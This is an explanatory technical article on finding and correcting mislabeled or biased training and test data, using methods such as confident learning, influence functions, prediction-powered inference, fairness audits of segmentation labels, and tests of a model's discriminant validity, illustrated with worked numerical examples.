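In the earlier example, 400 of 1,000 people are ill and have distinctive symptoms. If the records miss 160 of the ill at random, the model gives everyone with these symptoms a 60% chance of an "ill" label. Everyone with that label has the symptoms, so the threshold for "ill" is also 60%. The 160 missed people reach it, so the method flags them all. Removing them leaves 240 ill people and 600 healthy ones, and counting each remaining ill person 1.67 times restores the true balance of 400 to 600.

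If the 160 instead have a form of the illness that doctors never recognise, the model's predictions match the records, so the method flags nobody. The method can also flag correct labels. If the 160 were healthy despite their symptoms, the records would look the same as in the first case, and the method would remove all 160 labels.

Northcutt and colleagues rule out both problems by assuming that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true category. This assumption is reasonable when, for example, people mistake leopards for jaguars far more often than for bathtubs. But when a later study used the method to search for errors in well-known test sets, people confirmed only about half of the flagged labels as errors.

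A general-purpose language model might be better at catching consistent labeling mistakes because it hasn't trained on the labels it is checking. Nahum and colleagues combined the answers of four language models, all now several generations old, and compared them with the labels in four public datasets. Experts then reviewed the disagreements and concluded that 6% to 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. When the combined models were more than 95% confident in a different answer, the experts agreed with the models over two thirds of the time.

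The researchers also used the flags to clean training data without human review. Reversing or removing the labels that conflicted with the models' most confident predictions improved a smaller model trained on the data by up to 4%. Doing the same to random examples did not help.

Correcting the test labels changed which models looked best. GPT-4's score for ranking consistent texts above inconsistent ones rose from 0.81 to 0.93. DeBERTa, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on the original labels, fell from 0.84 to 0.80 and from second place to eighth of nine, probably because it had learned some of the labels' mistakes. However, the experts reviewed only the labels that differed from the language models' answers, so any mistake that the models and the original raters shared stayed in the corrected set. This would have favoured GPT-4, which was one of those models.

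### Tracing a bad prediction to its examples

Influence functions start from a different question: if one training example had counted slightly more, would the model do better or worse on a set of trusted examples? The answer is approximately

$$I_i=-\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

$\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss on training example $i$, which shows how a small change in each parameter would affect that loss. $\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the trusted examples. $H$ measures how sharply the training loss curves, which affects how far the parameters would move. If the two gradients point the same way, learning from example $i$ also lowers the loss on the trusted examples, and its score is negative. A positive score means learning from the example raises that loss, so its label may be wrong.

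Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tested this by relabelling a fifth of the handwritten nines in a dataset as fours. At one cut-off, the scores flagged almost 90% of the false fours and only 0.4% of the correct labels. The researchers then changed a fifth of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs in a set of chest X-rays. The false labels still tended to have higher scores, but their scores overlapped much more with those of the correct labels. For one misread X-ray, only three of the ten training images ranked most harmful had changed labels. Calculating $H$ for a large network is impractical, so the researchers used only the last layer, which may have made the scores less accurate.

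Min and colleagues applied the method to 15,000 human preference comparisons between chatbot replies, after reversing some choices to favour either longer or more sycophantic replies. Their trusted examples were comparisons in which the better reply was concise or did not flatter. The scores ranked a reversed choice above an untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, where chance is 50%. As few as 50 trusted examples were enough for good results. Trusted examples from a different dataset worked much less well, at 62%.

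They then searched the original, unaltered data for choices that favoured length. People reviewed the 100 most suspicious labels and judged 47 wrong and 38 correct; the other 15 were ties. In a random sample of 100 labels, they judged 13 wrong. Reversing all 100 suspicious labels without review would therefore have corrected 47 errors but introduced 38.

This method can find a consistent bias that confident learning would miss, because the trusted examples supply information that the training labels lack. The choice of examples also determines which biases it finds. A set of concise replies is good for exposing a preference for length, but the developer has to suspect that preference before collecting the set.

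### Correcting the total without finding the errors

Some questions, such as how many patients in a region have a disease, need only an accurate total. A developer can often get that total from a few verified labels without identifying which of the others are wrong.

A developer can correct for mislabeled cases by estimating the flip rates, which measure how often positives are marked negative and negatives are marked positive. Suppose a model labels 100,000 cases and marks 24% of them positive. The developer picks 500 at random and has experts establish the true answer for each. The experts find 200 positives, 80 of which the model missed, and no false positives. The miss rate is therefore 40%, and the true share is 24% divided by 0.6, or 40%. Applying that miss rate elsewhere is risky because it may differ. If the model marks 24% of patients positive at another hospital but misses only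 20% of positives there, again with no false positives, the true share is 30%, and using the old miss rate would wrongly give 40%.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, doesn't need separate flip rates. It measures the model's average error on the checked cases and adds it back to the model's overall average:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i-f(X_i)\right)$$

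The first term is the average of the model's labels $f$ over the $N$ unchecked cases. In the second term, $Y_i$ is the verified answer for one of the $n$ checked cases. The model's labels undercount by 80 cases in 500, or 16 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 24% + 16% = 40%. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

The 95% margin of error is

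$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the model's errors and $\sigma^2_f$ that of its labels. With 16% of cases missed and no false positives, the first variance is 0.16 × 0.84 = 0.134 and the second is 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.182. The margin comes to 3.2 points, almost all of it from the 500 checks.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
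| The model's labels alone | 24% | 23.7% to 24.3% |
| The 500 checked cases alone | 40% | 35.7% to 44.3% |
| Both together | 40% | 36.8% to 43.2% |

The model's labels add about as much precision as another 390 expert checks would, even though the model misses two fifths of the positives.

Less reliable labels can make the combined estimate worse than the checks alone. Suppose the model still marks 24% of cases positive, but half of those are false alarms, so that it misses 28 of the 40 positives in every 100 cases. The average shortfall is still 16 points and the estimate is still 40%, but the margin grows to 5.4 points, compared with 4.3 for the checks alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by choosing how much to rely on the model:

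$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i+\lambda\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_j)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(X_i)\right]$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the model. In this example, the best value is about 0.13, which brings the margin back to 4.3 points.

The basic method needs the checked cases to be a random sample of the same population as the rest. If the experts had checked only cases that the original model marked positive, they would have found no mistakes. The model must also be independent of the checked cases, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) notes, because a model trained on those cases would probably make fewer errors on them than elsewhere. When a developer has no suitable model and must train one on the verified labels, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) offers a way to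 use the labels both to train the model and to measure its errors. This gives more precise results than setting some of the labels aside for training.

Even with an accurate total, about 16,000 of the 100,000 cases still have a wrong label. The formula doesn't show which ones, so a new model trained on the data would learn the same error. The total may also hide differences between groups. If a tenth of the cases come from a minority, only about 50 of the checked cases will come from it, and the margin of error for that group will be about 10 percentage points.

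### Better outlines, same gap

Better labels don't remove every difference in a model's performance, because some cases are harder to learn. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) examines models that outline breast tumours on MRI scans and do worse for younger patients. The dataset had two outlines for each of 1,506 patients, one from expert radiologists and one from an existing program, whose outlines were worse for younger patients.

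The researchers trained models on equal numbers of patients from three age groups and scored how well the models' outlines overlapped with the experts', where 1 is a perfect match. The gap is the difference in score between the group with the best results, patients over about 55, and the group with the worst, which in most runs was patients up to 40.

| Training data | Gap |
|---|---|
| Experts' outlines | 0.040 |
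| Program's outlines for some younger patients | 0.042 |
| Program's outlines for some older patients | 0.057 |
| Experts' outlines, with equal numbers of easy and hard cases in each age group | 0.036 |
| Program's outlines for everyone | 0.066 |

Training on the program's outlines widened the gap by 66%. Balancing easy and hard cases hardly reduced it. The researchers conclude that tumours in younger women are harder to outline for reasons that case counts don't capture. Their tumours were on average 66% larger and varied more in size.

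Parikh and colleagues also conclude from the second and third rows that label quality did not cause the original gap, but that evidence is weak. They swapped only outlines that two experts had rated good and that closely matched the radiologists' own, so the labels changed very little. The gap still grew by over 40% when they did this for older patients, which is hard to dismiss as negligible. A gap also remained when every outline came from an expert, which is stronger evidence that labels aren't the whole explanation.

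The program's outlines also distorted the measurement. When the researchers used them to test the model trained on experts' outlines, the gap appeared to be 0.056 instead of 0.040. They call this the "biased ruler" effect.

### An audit that the model defeats

Most hospitals don't have a second, expert set of outlines, so *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) adapts confident learning to look for biased outlines without one. The method compares a model's confident predictions with the labels pixel by pixel, and reports how many labels look wrong in each group and whether the outlines seem too large or too small.

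The researchers tested the audit on 30,000 pictures of faces by shrinking the outlines for either half or all of the women. With half shrunk, the audit estimated an error rate of 15.0% for women and about 3% for men, and correctly detected that the women's outlines were too small. With all of them shrunk, both signals weakened, because the model had learned to predict small outlines for women and its predictions no longer differed from the labels. The audit therefore understates bias most when the bias affects every label for a group.

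Comparing the model's output with the faulty labels, as an ordinary evaluation would, was also misleading. As the share of shrunken outlines rose from 50% to 75%, the measured gap between men and women fell from 11.4 points to 10.0, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0. A developer relying on the measured gap would have thought the model was becoming fairer.

When all of the women's outlines were shrunk, training methods designed to resist random label errors left the gap at about 21 points, the same as ordinary training. The researchers reduced it to 8.9 points by giving the model each person's group during training, so that it could learn the two labelling styles separately, and then entering everyone as a member of the group with good labels. When only half of the outlines were wrong, this reduced the gap to 0.5 points. The method works only if one group has good labels and the developer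 knows which. When the group was instead chosen automatically, by its lower training loss, the gap was 16.1 points. A lower loss may also mean only that a group's pictures are easier.

### Choosing among labels

When the label itself is the problem, a developer may have several replacements to choose from. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, developed a measure called AEquity to help with that choice. The method trains a small network to compress and reconstruct the records of patients who share a label, then uses the learning curve to estimate how many records the network would need to learn them well. If that number differs greatly between Black and white patients with the same label, the label probably picks out different kinds of patient in the two groups.

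The researchers tested AEquity on data from the health-care tool that predicted costs, using 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white. Among patients at high predicted cost, the groups' scores differed by 0.47, which means one group needed about 39% more records than the other, since the scores are base-2 logarithms. When the label was the number of active chronic conditions, the difference was not distinguishable from zero. AEquity thus identified the same replacement label that had worked in the original study, using about 3% of the data.

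In a national health survey, the groups' scores differed by 1.00 for death within one year and 0.60 for death within five, so AEquity recommended the five-year label. But the two labels measure different outcomes, and a hospital that needs to know who may die within a year can't use the five-year label just because the groups' scores are closer. A label could also be equally unrelated to need in both groups and still pass. AEquity is therefore more useful for raising doubts about a label than for showing that it measures the right thing.

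Gulamali and colleagues also used the scores to decide which patients' chest X-rays to collect. This narrowed the gap in accuracy between Black and white patients by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis. But a smaller gap isn't always an improvement. For lung consolidation, the gap shrank while accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.63 for white patients and from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients. The researchers couldn't check the X-ray labels for errors because they had nothing more reliable to compare them with. They acknowledge that finding a distorted label creates a need for new, verified labels.

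### Does the model predict the wrong outcome better?

A developer can also check a finished model for signs that it has learned something unintended. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a statistical test. The developer names one or more acceptable stand-ins for the concept, such as grades for success at law school, and an outcome that the model shouldn't be predicting, such as race. The test then has four steps:

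1. Using separate data, convert the model's score into a probability for each outcome, so that the comparison depends on the information in the score and not on its original scale.
2. For each person, calculate the loss on every outcome.
3. Rank the outcomes for each person from best predicted to worst.
4. Test whether the forbidden outcome ranks worse than chance would explain.

The model passes only if good evidence shows that it predicts the acceptable outcomes better. A failure is inconclusive, since the dataset may be too small to show a real difference.

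Coston applied the test to a model that predicted first-year law school grades from admission test scores and college grades. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of them. A version trained to hide race also failed.

The result for race is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of the people in the data are white. A score with no information would become a constant 93% chance of being white, with an average log loss of 0.25. For grades above or below the median, the constant would be 50% and the loss 0.69. A useless score would therefore also seem to predict race better than grades, and would fail the test. For the ordinary model, how well its score ranks people is better evidence, because that measure doesn't depend on how common each outcome is. Its ranking accuracy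 was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, where 0.5 is chance. The version trained to hide race may have failed only because the groups are so unequal in size.

Coston also tested COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The analysis could not establish that COMPAS predicted rearrest better than it predicted whether someone was under 25. The same comparison with race also narrowly missed statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025.

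Passing the test would not have shown that COMPAS measures crime, because rearrest is itself a flawed proxy. Coston accepts this and presents the test as a necessary check that can't replace an argument for the chosen label.

### When nobody can supply the right label

All these repairs eventually need someone who can identify the right answer, but contested concepts may have several defensible answers. Suppose the 100,000 cases are online comments, and two panels with different views of what is toxic each check the same 500. One panel finds that the model's labels underestimate the share of toxic comments by 16 percentage points, and the other finds that they underestimate it by 6, so the corrected estimates are 40% and 30%. Checking more comments would make both estimates more precise but would not remove the disagreement. Averaging them would give 35%, which neither panel thinks is correct.

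*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) draws on research that treats disagreement over labels as information about the concept rather than error. It proposes ways to test a measure when there is no agreed true value. Researchers first write down what the concept includes and excludes, and collect examples that most people would place clearly high, clearly low or on the borderline. They then check whether the measure ranks the examples sensibly, agrees with related measures, and captures more than obvious irrelevant features such as topic or length.

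Some researchers measure a scientific paper's novelty by how much its text differs from earlier papers, but unfamiliar vocabulary would also raise that score. To correct for this, Li and colleagues suggest having a language model rewrite the paper on the same topic without its new contribution, then subtracting the rewritten version's score from the original's. This may help, but the language model has to identify what counts as the new contribution, which is much of what the researchers wanted to measure.

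In other cases there is a right answer, but people can't recognise it. Suppose the experts who check the 500 medical cases overlook a quarter of the true positives, all of which the model has missed too. The corrected estimate is then 30% positive instead of the true 40%. The margin of error also shrinks, from 3.2 points to 2.1, because the experts agree with the model more often, so the wrong estimate looks more certain.

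People who rate chatbots face this problem when, for instance, they judge a summary of a text too long for them to read. Min and colleagues note that AI assistants can help raters with such work, but that it is uncertain whether this will be enough as the tasks get harder. Researchers can test methods for helping raters on tasks that experts can judge and ordinary raters can't, using the experts' answers to see whether a method works. These tests can show which methods are promising, but they can't produce verified labels for questions that experts can't judge either.
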